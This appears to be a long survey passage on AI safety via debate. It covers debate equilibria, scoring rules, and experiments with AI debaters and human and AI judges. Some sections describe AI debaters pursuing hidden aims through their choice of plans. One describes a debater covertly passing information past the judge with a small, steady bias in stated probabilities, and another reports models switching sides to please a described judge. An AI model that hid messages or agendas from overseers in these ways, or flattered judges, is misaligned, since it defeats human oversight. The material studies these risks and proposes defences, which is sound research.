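The prospects are better when the judge knows that a few facts matter most. Suppose the first fact accounts for up to half of the possible variation in the answer, the second for up to a quarter, and so on. Even if each statement reveals only one binary digit of one fact, the error after *N* rounds is at most *L*/2^⌊√*N*⌋, where *L* bounds the variation and the brackets mean rounding down. After 16 rounds, that is a sixteenth of *L*. A plan whose value depends mainly on cost might fit this description, but one that could fail because of any of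 a thousand details would not.

These results assume a judge who starts with accurate beliefs about how the world usually is. Kovařík and Carey warn that the worst-case failures they constructed might become normal if the judge is biased.

### Rewarding the side with more evidence

If the judge can't check anything, rewarding debaters by the verdict may produce no information. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) shows that in a zero-sum debate where debaters can send any message without penalty, the judge may do no better at equilibrium than without a debate. In this outcome, called a babbling equilibrium, the judge ignores the debaters because they are uninformative, and they have no reason to be informative because the judge ignores them. Bob's corrections don't break the equilibrium, because he can make them as freely as Alice can make her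 claims.

The judge can do much better when arguments can be checked, even if both sides care only about winning. In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett and Conitzer (2025) imagine a politician who wants to know whether past minimum wage increases coincided with higher or lower productivity. Of 40 increases, 32 support one side and 8 support the other. Two economists argue opposite sides, and the politician has time to check only four examples from each. Both economists can easily find four, so the examples alone don't show which side is right.

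The politician can still find out which economist has more examples by announcing an arbitrary preference in advance, such as for countries whose names have seven letters. The economist with 32 examples is more likely to have some that fit. That economist can choose four examples in 35,960 ways, compared with 70 for the economist with 8. If the politician ranks all the possible sets at random and sides with whoever submits the higher-ranked one, the wrong economist, who has 8 examples, wins 70 times in 36,030, or about 0.2% of the time. When each economist also knows which examples the other has, a more elaborate rule picks the right one at least 99.99% of the time.

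A rule like this must cover nearly 65 million possible sets for each economist because the politician doesn't know in advance which examples exist. Finding the best rule is also hard in general. Heckett and Conitzer prove that even deciding whether a perfect rule exists is NP-complete, so no known method solves every such problem quickly.

For choices among actions, the larger difficulty is that the better plan may not have more arguments in its favour. The case for plan B rests almost entirely on one harm that plan A would cause. A rule that rewards having more arguments would favour plan A if plan A's supporters could list dozens of small benefits.

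### Why a losing debater gambles

In Go, a player who is behind often starts a large fight. This usually worsens the final score but improves the chance of winning, which is all that counts. Irving and colleagues expect debaters who are behind to take similar risks when the judge only picks a winner.

Suppose the judge's opinion runs from −1, entirely for Bob, to 1, entirely for Alice. If Alice argues soberly, the judge will finish at −0.2 and she will lose. She could instead make a dramatic claim that has a 20% chance of bringing the judge to 0.5 and an 80% chance of leaving the judge at −0.9. Her average result falls to

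0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (−0.9) = −0.62,

but her chance of winning rises from zero to 20%. Bob will try to expose the claim, and the 80% reflects his success. This doesn't deter Alice, because a debater caught bluffing loses no more than one who argued honestly and lost.

Irving and colleagues note that such gambles can be useful, for example when a losing debater searches for a subtle argument that turns out to matter. To discourage harmful gambles, they propose that the judge give Alice a score between −1 and 1 and give Bob the negative of that score. Alice would then prefer a score of −0.2 to a gamble that averages −0.62.

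Graded scores can also correct the choice between plans A and B, if the hidden harm is large enough. Suppose the harm is 10 instead of 4, so that plan A would leave the town worse off by 4. When only winning counts, A still beats B 70% of the time. If the judge instead scores the difference in value between the plans, a debater who recommends A against B gets 2 when the judge misses the harm and −8 when the judge sees it. The average is

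0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−8) = −1,

and the debaters switch to B. (Dividing the scores by 10 fits them onto the scale and changes nothing else.) With the original harm of 4, the average is 0.8, so they still recommend A. In effect, the score counts 30% of the harm, which is enough to change the recommendation only when the harm exceeds about 6.7.

Rewarding debaters by their share of the votes doesn't have this effect. Kenton and colleagues averaged votes, which makes training smoother, but the average reward still equals the chance of winning one vote. Plan A would get 70% of the votes on average whether its hidden harm was 10 or 10,000. Vote shares can also reward quibbling. Critics in the maths experiments learned to complain about ambiguous wording, which won them some votes but seldom a majority.

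Graded scores also have drawbacks. The judge has to supply more information, and Irving and colleagues were unsure how to get consistent scores from people. A debater who would have stopped after winning now gains by making a good plan look excellent. The scale also has a lowest score, so if −1 already means "much worse", the judge can't score a catastrophe any lower.

### Many plans that would all win

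When several plans would satisfy the judge equally well, a system can choose among them to serve its own aims. Pfau and Irving describe this danger in *Unexploitable search*, using the example of an AI system that advises researchers on which experiments to run. Each recommendation is sound, but the system consistently fails to mention things the researchers have overlooked.

A commenter objected that an opponent could win the debate by pointing out the omission, which would also improve the advice. That works if people recognise the problem once somebody explains it. The reply was that some problems are hard to explain, and that a system could spread its preparations over many steps, none of which looks harmful alone.

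Pfau and Irving therefore want the system to choose at random among the solutions that score well. They propose a zero-sum game to train it to do so:

1. Bob secretly chooses a rule that labels some outputs "evil".
2. Alice chooses an output without seeing the rule.
3. If Bob's rule doesn't label her output evil, Alice wins.
4. If it does, Bob wins only if he can produce an output with a similar score that his rule doesn't label evil.

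Suppose the judge rates four flood plans equally, and plan 1 secretly serves Alice's own aims. If she always recommends plan 1, Bob can call every plan except plan 2 evil, offer plan 2 and win. Her best strategy is to pick one of the four at random, which gives her a 25% chance of choosing the one plan Bob allows. Bob doesn't have to know her aims, and his rule can be arbitrary, because its purpose is to penalize any predictable choice.

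If every harmful output has a harmless counterpart with a similar score, random choice makes at least half of Alice's outputs harmless. Another commenter thought this was far too weak and worried that the game would push a well-behaved Alice into choosing harmful outputs half the time. The reply was that when nearly all high-scoring outputs are harmless, nearly all random choices will be too. The game is also meant to stop a system from pursuing one hidden aim across many decisions. If one of two acceptable plans serves that aim each time, a system choosing at random has only about a one in a million chance of picking that plan 20 times in a row. This doesn't help much if a single bad plan could be catastrophic, and according to the reply, the game probably wouldn't be enough in that case.

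Random choice can also lose value when the judge's standard is loose. If plans worth 4 and 6 both count as good enough, choosing between them at random yields 5 on average. A more discriminating judge would leave fewer such choices to be made at random.

Developers could reward randomness directly, but a system can satisfy this reward trivially, for instance by varying the names in a program while keeping the same security hole. Pfau and Irving suggest restricting Bob to rules that a short written prompt can express, since no short prompt describes an arbitrary renaming. One commenter preferred to penalise a system for departing from what a competent person would do. The reply was that this would limit the system to roughly human ability and require a steady supply of human demonstrations.

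The game also needs a system that can choose at random. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested six models on a version of matching pennies, in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. An opponent who had learned a model's habits could earn 16% to 56% more than the equilibrium payoff. When the models had access to a randomiser, this gain fell to 14% or less, and for Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna it was indistinguishable from zero. A randomiser therefore solves much of the practical problem, as long as training gives the system a reason to use it.

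Pfau and Irving presented the game without testing it. One test proposed in the comments is to take a model that has learned to write insecure code and check whether playing the game brings its rate of security holes back to normal. Pfau and Irving also warn that if Alice and Bob share a hidden aim, the two might cooperate to avoid exploring the solutions that would expose it.

### Winning arguments with a second purpose

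Even when only one plan can win, a debater can usually choose among several winning arguments for it. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and Alice can prove it in many ways. She chooses evidence that also suggests the damage came from neglected maintenance, which the judge hasn't asked about. The verdict is correct, but if the town next decides who should pay for the repairs, Alice has already influenced that decision.

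Holland and colleagues describe such a debater as maximising

*U* = Φ + λΨ,

where Φ is the task objective, here winning the debate, and Ψ is a latent objective, some other effect of what the debater says. The number λ sets how much the latent objective matters. The danger comes from strategies that keep the chance of winning acceptably high while raising Ψ.

Bob has little reason to interfere, because he gains by exposing whatever would change the verdict, and pointing out that all of Alice's evidence concerns maintenance wouldn't make the bridge safe. Irving and colleagues suggested letting each debater see the other's internal computations, which would make deliberate lies easy to discover. That might also reveal Alice's second purpose to Bob, but the rules would have to reward him for reporting it. Kovařík and Carey consider a separate debate about whether a debater is arguing fairly,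 but think it might be even harder to judge than the original question.

Holland and colleagues measure the effect in the 2023 protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in which Alice states the probability of each step. She can pass on the answer to an unrelated yes-or-no question by adding a small amount Δ to every probability if the answer is yes and subtracting Δ if it is no. Her chance of winning hardly changes as long as Δ is below 1/(16*d*), where *d* is again 150 times the Lipschitz constant *K*, rounded up. For *K* = 1, this limit is 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points.

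Suppose there are 5.76 million steps, each of which would be 1 half the time without the bias. The bias then adds or removes about 2,400 ones, while chance typically moves the total by about 1,200. Someone who knew what to look for could infer Alice's answer correctly about 98% of the time. Until most of the secret has been revealed, the information revealed grows at least in proportion to Δ² times the number of rounds, so a debater who halves the bias needs about four times as many rounds to reveal the same amount.

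This channel seems a remote danger because few debates would last for millions of rounds. Debaters who use ordinary language have much easier channels. If two arguments would win equally well, Alice can convey a yes or a no in a single turn by choosing between them.

Holland and colleagues' remedy is to reward Bob for catching persistent bias. He can challenge the last *W* rounds together, and the judge then resamples each round and averages Alice's errors, which tends to cancel random errors but not a constant bias. With this check, an unbiased Alice defending a true claim still wins at least three-fifths of the time. If her bias is 1/(*d*√*W*) or more, she wins at most 1/150 of the time.

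The check needs many samples because detecting smaller biases requires many more rounds. When *K* = 1, the window has to cover 256 rounds to catch a bias of 1/2,400 and 1,024 rounds to catch half that bias. By the formula in the proof, a challenge to 256 rounds would require about 11 billion samples, compared with about 20 million for a single round. Alice could also avoid the check by raising her probabilities in odd rounds and lowering them in even ones, and a reader who knew the pattern could still decode her answer.

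## Experiments with AI debaters on moral and disputed questions

Experimenters who test debate on moral or political choices need a measure other than accuracy. One long-standing option is to count how many listeners change their minds.

### Project Debater and the audience vote

In 2012, IBM began work on Project Debater, a system that argued against human debaters about public policy. *An autonomous debating system* (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021) describes how the system found arguments in about 400 million newspaper articles and arranged them into speeches. IBM wanted to test how well a machine could argue, not to supervise AI systems, and did not train the system on judges' verdicts.

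In February 2019, Project Debater debated Harish Natarajan, a champion debater, on whether governments should subsidise preschool, before an audience of about 800 people, according to ZME Science. The audience voted before and after the debate, and Natarajan won because he gained more votes. In the first vote, 79% favoured subsidies and 13% opposed them. Project Debater argued in favour, so it could gain at most 21 percentage points, while Natarajan could gain 87. If each had won over a tenth of the people who didn't yet agree with them, Project Debater would have gained about 2 points and Natarajan about 9. The result therefore depended on the starting split as well as on who argued better.

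IBM also asked its audiences which side had taught them more. Slonim said in Scientific American's *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too* that the system scored significantly higher than its human opponents on this question in almost every debate. Rewarding debaters for informing people could therefore favour a different side than rewarding them for winning votes.

To track progress without live audiences, Slonim and colleagues had 20 raters read speeches on each of 78 motions. The raters scored how strongly they agreed that the system had debated decently, and the average was at least 4 out of 5 on 50 of the motions. These scores measure debating skill, so a system could score well while recommending a harmful public policy.

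### Moral dilemmas before an AI judge

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, published in October 2025, tested debate as a safety method on questions about what to do. The researchers collected 300 questions, most of which were about choosing between two actions. One was whether a scientist should keep working on an invention that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Another 50 were contested questions of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity.

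Four models served as debaters: o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The judge was a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers treated an answer as a debater's prior belief if the debater gave it consistently. They asked each debater every question five times and recorded its most common answer, then reworded the question and asked again. They dropped any question on which at least one debater changed its answer, which left 145 questions.

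The filter probably removed many of the hardest dilemmas. Few people would dispute the answers to some of the remaining questions, such as whether a judge should take a bribe or whether a personal trainer should invent qualifications. Others are harder, such as whether a doctor who would have to pay for the supplies should perform a life-saving operation that the patient's insurance won't cover.

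Each debater had three turns of about 200 words. In one format, the two debaters wrote at the same time, and every pair of models argued both sides of every question. In the other, they took turns. The researchers also ran consultancies with two rounds of questions from the judge.

The researchers used the debaters' wins to calculate Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. If two debaters have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the first should win with probability

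P = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)).

When the debaters wrote at the same time, o3 was rated 110.7 and Gemini 2.0 Flash −88.3. These ratings imply that o3 had a 76% chance of beating Gemini 2.0 Flash, and it won 80% of their debates. But the ratings measure only persuasion, so a debater that talked the judge into taking bribes would also be rated highly.

### Choosing a side to suit the judge

Before each consultancy and each debate with alternating turns, the researchers asked a model which side it wanted to defend. They also described to it a judge who would probably disagree with its usual answer. For example, a model that put duty above retribution might face a vindictive judge who approved of vigilantes.

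All four models often switched to the side that the described judge would prefer, but they rarely switched when the researchers left out the description of the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more as consultants, while the two OpenAI models switched more in debates, so having an opponent didn't consistently discourage switching.

The instructions partly explain this, since they told the models that the goal was to convince the judge and win. None of the models had been trained on verdicts. The experiment shows that they could work out what a judge wanted to hear and would argue for it. Training on verdicts would reward models for doing this whenever it won the debate.

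It remains unclear how often it would win. The described judges never took part, because the researchers told the real judge to be objective and gave it no personality. The researchers therefore measured how often models switched sides, but not whether switching helped.

A debater does nothing wrong by switching positions to please the judge if the judge's current preference should settle the question. But if the answer should be what the judge would conclude after reflection, a debater that endorses vigilante justice to please a vindictive judge misses a chance to correct a mistake.

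### Does believing an argument make it more persuasive?

All four models had higher Elo ratings when they defended their usual answers than when they argued against them. Consultants were also more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. The researchers conclude that these results support debate's central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They define lying as defending something one doesn't believe, whether or not it is true.

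But the judge may have shared the debaters' beliefs. If every model disapproves of bribery, the debater who opposes the bribe is sincere and also has a sympathetic judge, and the experiment can't separate these two advantages. A better test would take questions on which the debaters disagree and compare how often each persuades the judge when arguing for the same answer, since the judge's own leaning would then affect both equally.

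The verdicts give some reason to suspect the judge's leaning. On a typical question, the judge kept choosing the same side, whoever defended it.

| Format | Verdicts per question | Share agreeing with the majority | Share expected from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 8 | 77.7% | 64% |
| Debate, alternating turns | 12 | 85.9% | 61% |
| Debate, simultaneous turns | 24 | 84.5% | 58% |

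Coin tosses would also give more than 50%, because a small number of tosses rarely splits evenly. The researchers think the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial part. Agreement isn't necessarily a bad sign, though, because a good judge should reject a bribe every time. To find out what the debates contributed, the researchers would have had to ask for the judge's opinion beforehand, which they suggest for future work.

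To test argument quality, they gave another model, GPT-5-chat, pairs of arguments by the same debater, one for its usual answer and one against it, without saying which was which. GPT-5-chat tended to rate the arguments *against* the usual answer as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence, which is puzzling because those arguments won less often.

The researchers' tentative explanation is that lying takes people more effort and often leads them to tell longer, more elaborate stories, but they don't know whether this applies to AI systems. Another possibility is that the unpopular side takes more work to argue, since a debater who defends a bribe has to find evidence and examples, while one who opposes it can rely on the judge's agreement. In either case, experimenters can't simply use argument quality as a substitute for accuracy, because here the side that usually lost had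 the better arguments.

Even if sincere debaters are more persuasive, this helps only when their beliefs are right. Debaters trained on similar data may share a mistaken moral view, and their sincerity would then make the mistake harder to correct. The researchers also consider their method of measuring beliefs relatively weak.

The experiments used no human judges. An AI judge instructed to be objective has nothing at stake in the decision, whereas a resident judging a debate about a dam might lose their home. People may also resist arguments that challenge their values, or resent a machine for making them. The experiments can't show whether debate would change such a person's mind, or whether the person would later be glad it had.

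### People with strong views about COVID-19

Experiments with human judges come closer to this situation when they use factual questions on which people hold strong opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged whether claims about the disease were true. The claims came from a set of 121 that experts had checked against journal articles. Participants gave an answer, then took part in a debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, where they could question the AI systems, and then answered again. The AI systems had access to relevant sources.

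| Judges | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate helped both sceptics and people with mainstream views by about seven points. Its advantage over consultancy was large for people with mainstream views, but only 4.7 points and not statistically significant for sceptics. In the conference version of the paper, Rahman and colleagues report an advantage of 4 to 10 points across claims about COVID-19 and climate change.

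Before they heard any arguments, judges with mainstream views were only two to four points more accurate than sceptics, so the judges' general views seem to have mattered less than one might expect. Many of the claims were too specific for a general outlook to settle. For example, someone could accept or reject the claim that homemade cloth masks block bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks, whatever they thought of public health advice. A debate about the value of wildlife would challenge a person's outlook more directly.

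Debate helped mainly by protecting correct answers, since one of the two systems was there to defend them. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, the judge kept that answer only about half the time.

Debate was less successful at correcting confident mistakes. Among judges who started with a wrong answer and at least 70% confidence, a third changed their minds after a debate, compared with 42% after a consultancy, but this difference was not significant. On a moral question, observers couldn't tell whether the debate had protected good judgement or left a prejudice in place.

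Rahman and colleagues also used the Brier score to measure how well the judges' confidence matched the truth. The score is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the truth, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. Always answering "50%" gives 0.25. Judges did better than that after debates (0.231) and worse after consultancies (0.335).

The debaters persuaded people mostly with conflicting evidence, which two AI raters both detected in 67% of debates. They seldom told stories or appealed to empathy. Evidence can't persuade people as much on a question of values, so debaters might rely more on stories and empathy there.

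### Judges who already know what the AI recommends

People who evaluate an AI system's advice will often know which answer it favours before any debate begins. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects their judgement. They told participants that a model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". The model was right on 75% of the questions, which covered law, medicine and the invented language Lojban.

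In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each with help from GPT-3.5. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which resembles a debate with one turn per side. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for those who hadn't read the arguments. The difference in improvement between the groups was not significant, and neither group beat the model's own accuracy of 75%.

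Reading both sides made people less inclined to follow the model. It also made them more accurate when the model was wrong, though Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison. This benefit hardly affected the overall result because the model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions. It could matter much more for choices among actions, since one bad plan may do more harm than several good ones can offset.

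Participants found the right answer in 72 cases where the model had originally picked the wrong one. In 40 of these, they caught the model contradicting itself or pieced together useful information from several questions. A more capable system would probably contradict itself less, and on a moral question its answers could be consistent and still objectionable.

The second experiment gave people much more time. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read an answer from GPT-4 and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. Half also received questions from the model to guide their research. The guided group was 73% accurate and the other group 74%. Ten people who did the research without AI help were also 73% accurate.

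The research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when the answer was wrong. This happened in both groups, despite a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people grew more confident whenever they found support for any part of the answer.

A judge deciding on a plan could easily do the same. Most plans have some real advantages, so a judge who knows that the AI system favours the dam can find plenty of support for it. If the developer hides the system's recommendation until after the debate, the judge at least starts without this influence.

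### The same evidence in a more persuasive style

Rahman and colleagues studied judges' prior opinions. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, from October 2026, tested whether a debater can exploit the judge through style alone. The researchers generated debates about four detective stories, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's speeches in one of four ways: making them longer, adding jargon, using fallacies, or placing information to anchor the judge's view. The rewritten side was sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

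Each of 369 people judged one debate. On average, rewriting a side's speeches moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards it. The researchers calculate this shift as

Δ = ½ [P(A wins | A's speeches rewritten) − P(A wins | B's speeches rewritten)],

so the difference between rewriting Alice's speeches and rewriting Bob's is twice as large, about 17 points. The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was significant by itself.

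A shift of this size could change which plan debaters learn to recommend. A plan that would normally win 55% of its debates would win about 46% if a rival's style lowered that rate by 8.6 percentage points. If both sides used the same style, the effects might cancel out, but the experiment didn't test this.

The researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the rewritten side and none away from it, so an arbitrary change of style would probably have a smaller effect. But training debaters on verdicts also selects for whatever persuades the judge, which makes this selection partly realistic.

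Only 30% of participants identified the side with the rewritten speeches. Those who did chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. This might mean that spotting the technique protects people, or that people look for tricks on the side they already distrust.

Participants who based their explanations on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on other things, such as motive. A developer could therefore try directing judges towards physical evidence in factual debates, but judges would have no comparable evidence for weighing a burial ground against a safer town.

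### Who gains from speaking first

Speaking order also affected judges' accuracy in the detective debates. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, but only 41% when it spoke second. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* found that its AI judge instead favored the second speaker. Each pair of models held 290 debates with alternating turns, so an unbiased judge would have given the second speaker about 145 wins. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won far more than that.

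Each detective story had a fixed speaking order, with the culprit's accuser speaking first in two stories and second in the other two. The 22-point difference could therefore partly reflect two of the mysteries being easier, which makes it hard to conclude that people remember the first speech and AI judges the last. The moral debates are better evidence of an order effect, because both models in each pair took a turn at speaking second.

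Developers can avoid the problem by having debaters write simultaneously, or check for it by swapping the speaking order, as Kovařík and Carey suggest.

### Changing more than one answer

Carro and colleagues tested whether debate changes a person's wider view of a topic or only their answer to the question being debated. Their 2026 experiments covered ten little-known topics, such as supersonic passenger aircraft, with ten specific questions on each. A person who thinks no such aircraft ever flew will probably get several of the questions on that topic wrong.

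In one condition, people read a debate about one question and then answered another on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as the 57.6% for people who answered the question they had seen debated. This suggests that the correction carried over, but both the result and the comparison are imprecise, and 58.4% wasn't significantly better than guessing.

Researchers could use this design for value questions because it doesn't require a correct answer. If a debate about a dam convinces someone that wildlife deserves more weight, they should also give it more weight when judging a road through a forest. If they don't, the debate may have changed their verdict on the dam without changing their values. Even a lasting change wouldn't show that the new view was better.

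Carro and colleagues also found that confident judges were more reliable. People who had read a debate about the question itself were right 61.3% of the time overall, but those who were at least 75% confident were right 74.0% of the time. A developer could act only on confident verdicts for factual questions and send the rest back for more work, but the same rule could give the most dogmatic people the greatest influence on moral questions.

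### AI judges that stand in for people

If human judges are expensive or disagree, a developer might use AI judges to represent people with different views. Rahman and colleagues tried this by giving GPT-4o the age, politics, COVID-19 beliefs and other characteristics of each human participant. After debates, these judges were 78.5% accurate when the debaters knew the judges' descriptions and 77.3% when they didn't. The human judges reached 70.1%, and GPT-4o without a description reached 69.8%.

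The descriptions made the AI judges more accurate, but no more likely to agree with the people they represented. After debates, an AI judge with a description reached the same verdict as its human counterpart 66.1% of the time, compared with 67.9% for one without a description and 50% expected by chance. A developer may welcome a stand-in that is right more often than the person on factual questions, but a stand-in that gives a different answer a third of the time fails to represent that person on questions of value.

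Carro and colleagues instead gave AI judges true or false beliefs. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, debate widened the accuracy gap between the two groups. Accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% among judges with true beliefs and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% among those with false ones. Consultancy narrowed the gap, lowering accuracy to 75% among judges with true beliefs and raising it from 11% to 21% among those with false ones. The effect of debate on judges with false beliefs varied by model. Their accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro but fell from 16.7% to 5.6% with GPT-5.2.

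A panel of AI judges, each assigned a point of view, could become more divided after hearing good arguments in the same debate. But this division may only reflect the judges' instructions. The researchers told them to answer from the assigned point of view and also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, and they acknowledge that a model might interpret these instructions as contradictory.

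An AI judge that represents a resident in a debate about a dam would face the same difficulty. It should correct the resident's mistake about how many homes the dam would flood, but it shouldn't abandon the resident's attachment to the river just because a debater argued well. To do this, it would need to distinguish the resident's factual beliefs from their values, and people can't always do that even with their own opinions.

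## Honesty when advisers are rewarded by what happens afterwards

A developer who doesn't trust a judge's verdict can wait and reward advice by its results. An adviser who predicts the cost of a dam then gains nothing by impressing the judge, because the reward depends on the final bill. But advice also influences which results anyone sees, and this gives advisers new reasons to mislead.

### How a scoring rule rewards honesty

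A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can't expect to do better than by stating what they believe. Let *S*(*p*, *q*) be the average score of someone who states the probability *p* but believes it is *q*. The rule is proper if

*S*(*q*, *q*) ≥ *S*(*p*, *q*) for every *p* and *q*,

and strictly proper if every dishonest forecast scores worse.

Squared error, the basis of the Brier score, is strictly proper. The forecaster loses (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it doesn't, so the expected loss is

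*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

An honest forecast makes the last term zero. The remaining term, *q*(1 − *q*), depends only on how uncertain the event is and is largest at even odds. A forecaster who can't influence the event can't reduce this term. Most work on scoring rules assumes that forecasters can't influence the event, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out.

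### When the forecast decides the action

The assumption fails when people act on the forecast. Suppose action A would succeed with probability 0.6 and action B with probability 0.1. An adviser forecasts both, and the town takes the action with the higher forecast. The town sees only that action's result, so only that forecast counts towards the adviser's loss.

| Forecasts for A and B | Town's choice | Chance of success | Adviser's expected loss |
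|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 10% (honest) | A | 60% | 0.24 |
| 5% and 10% | B | 10% | 0.09 |
| 60% and 61% | B | 10% | 0.35 |

The adviser does best by understating A's chance of success, because nobody then tries A and the adviser isn't penalized for the lie. Overstating B's chance would also change the town's choice, but B's result would then count against the adviser. If A has a 60% chance of success, the adviser gains from misleading the town whenever B's chance is below 40%. An action that was certain to fail would be ideal for the adviser, because its expected loss would be zero.

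Changing the formula doesn't solve the problem. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats an example that Othman and Sandholm gave in 2010 using the logarithmic rule. One action succeeds half the time and the other a quarter of the time. An honest adviser scores −0.69 on average, while one who persuades the town to take the worse action scores −0.56. A symmetric scoring rule treats success and failure alike, so the developer doesn't have to specify which outcomes are better. Othman and Sandholm proved that no such rule guarantees that someone who always takes the best-looking action will get the best one.

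Similar problems arise in decision markets, which Robin Hanson proposed as a way to choose actions by pooling forecasts. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes a manager who wants to hire whichever of two programmers is more likely to finish on time. Experts forecast each programmer's chances, and each expert is paid the difference between their forecast's score and the previous forecast's score. The manager hires the programmer with the higher final forecast and cancels all payments for forecasts about the other.

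Suppose the market gives the first programmer 60% and the second 80%, and an expert knows that the first figure should be 70%. Correcting it honestly earns nothing, because the manager will still hire the second programmer. But if the expert also lowers the second forecast to 65%, the manager hires the first programmer and the expert gets paid for the correction.

### Giving every action a chance

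Chen and colleagues solve this by having the decision-maker choose partly at random. Every action has some chance *d*ₐ, and the adviser's score for the action taken is divided by that chance. If *s*ₐ is the expected score for the forecast about action *a*, the adviser expects

Σ *d*ₐ × (*s*ₐ / *d*ₐ) = Σ *s*ₐ.

The chances cancel out, so the adviser no longer gains by steering the choice. In the town's case, an honest adviser expects a total loss of 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33, whichever action the town favours. Stating 5% for A raises the expected total loss to about 0.63.

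If the town takes the better-looking action 99% of the time, its chance of success falls only from 60% to 59.5%. But the adviser's losses then vary widely. If the town tries B and it succeeds, an honest adviser loses 0.81 ÷ 0.01 = 81. Chen and colleagues show that the decision-maker's largest possible payment grows without limit as the chance of taking any action approaches zero.

They also prove that strict honesty about every action requires giving every action a nonzero probability of being chosen, because the adviser's reward can't depend on the accuracy of a forecast about an action that is never taken. Hudson objects that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action, however small the probability. In machine learning, very rare actions would also require enormous amounts of training data.

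### Giving the adviser a share in the result

The town could instead ask for a recommendation and pay the adviser more when it turns out well. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows that this can reveal the best action for a broad class of preferences. *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer) examines what else an adviser can have a reason to reveal. A decision scoring rule pays the adviser based on their prediction for the recommended action and the outcome that follows.

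In one simple version, the adviser recommends an action and states its expected value *m*. If the result is worth *y*, the adviser receives

*my* − *m*²/2.

Let success be worth 1 and failure 0. Recommending A and honestly stating its value as 0.6 earns 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.18 = 0.18 on average. Overstating A's value as 0.9 lowers this to 0.135, and recommending B and stating its value honestly earns only 0.005.

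This is like buying shares in the project. Each share pays 1 if the project succeeds, and its price rises as the adviser buys more. The adviser buys shares until the next one would cost more than its expected payoff, which reveals the project's expected value. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, apart from some degenerate cases, every proper decision scoring rule amounts to giving or selling the adviser such shares, at prices that don't depend on the recommended action.

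The adviser can therefore have a strict incentive to reveal the best action and its expected value, but nothing else. If the town also paid for accuracy about other things, such as the chance of collapse, the adviser would have a reason to recommend the action whose outcome was easiest to predict. Under one standard scoring rule, an honest forecast of ten equally likely outcomes scores 0.1, while an honest forecast of one certain disaster scores 1.

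The town also has to assign a number to every result. Hudson points out that this is often difficult, and that a result might change people's values or their ability to report honestly. An adviser with a share in the town's reported satisfaction gains from anything that raises it, including misleading the residents who report it.

### Why a critic can't profit from failure

Oesterheld and Conitzer extend their result to several advisers with different information. If the other advisers' information doesn't rule out anything an adviser might know, that adviser's pay must still follow a proper decision scoring rule. Such a rule can't let an adviser bet against the project, because an adviser who profits from failure has a reason to recommend a bad plan.

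This makes it hard to reward advisers by results while keeping the rewards of debate zero-sum. If Alice received the value of the town's chosen plan and Bob received the negative of that value, Bob would want the town to adopt the worst plan available. When the reward depends on the verdict instead, what happens after the debate doesn't affect Bob's reward.

The town also cannot pay advisers according to how much they change its beliefs. One adviser might discover that the town should build a levee instead of a dam, while another confirms the existing plan. If both expect the town's final choice to be equally valuable, they must receive the same expected pay. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest paying more to advisers whose information looks valuable in advance.

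Fixing the advisers' roles allows more specialised arrangements. In one example, an adviser who knows the best action recommends it and receives a share of the result. A second adviser can't overrule the recommendation, so the town can safely pay that adviser for an accurate forecast of its outcome.

### Competing to be accurate

Hudson makes competition work by having the advisers compete on accuracy. Alice and Bob each forecast the result of every action, and each receives their own score minus the other's. The town judges each action by the more favourable of its two forecasts, then takes the action that looks best.

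In the original example, both advisers now do best by saying that A has a 60% chance. If both say 5%, the town chooses B and they tie. But if Bob changes his forecast to 60%, the town chooses A and he beats Alice by (0.05 − 0.6)², or about 0.30. Neither gains by steering the town towards a more predictable action, since that raises both scores equally.

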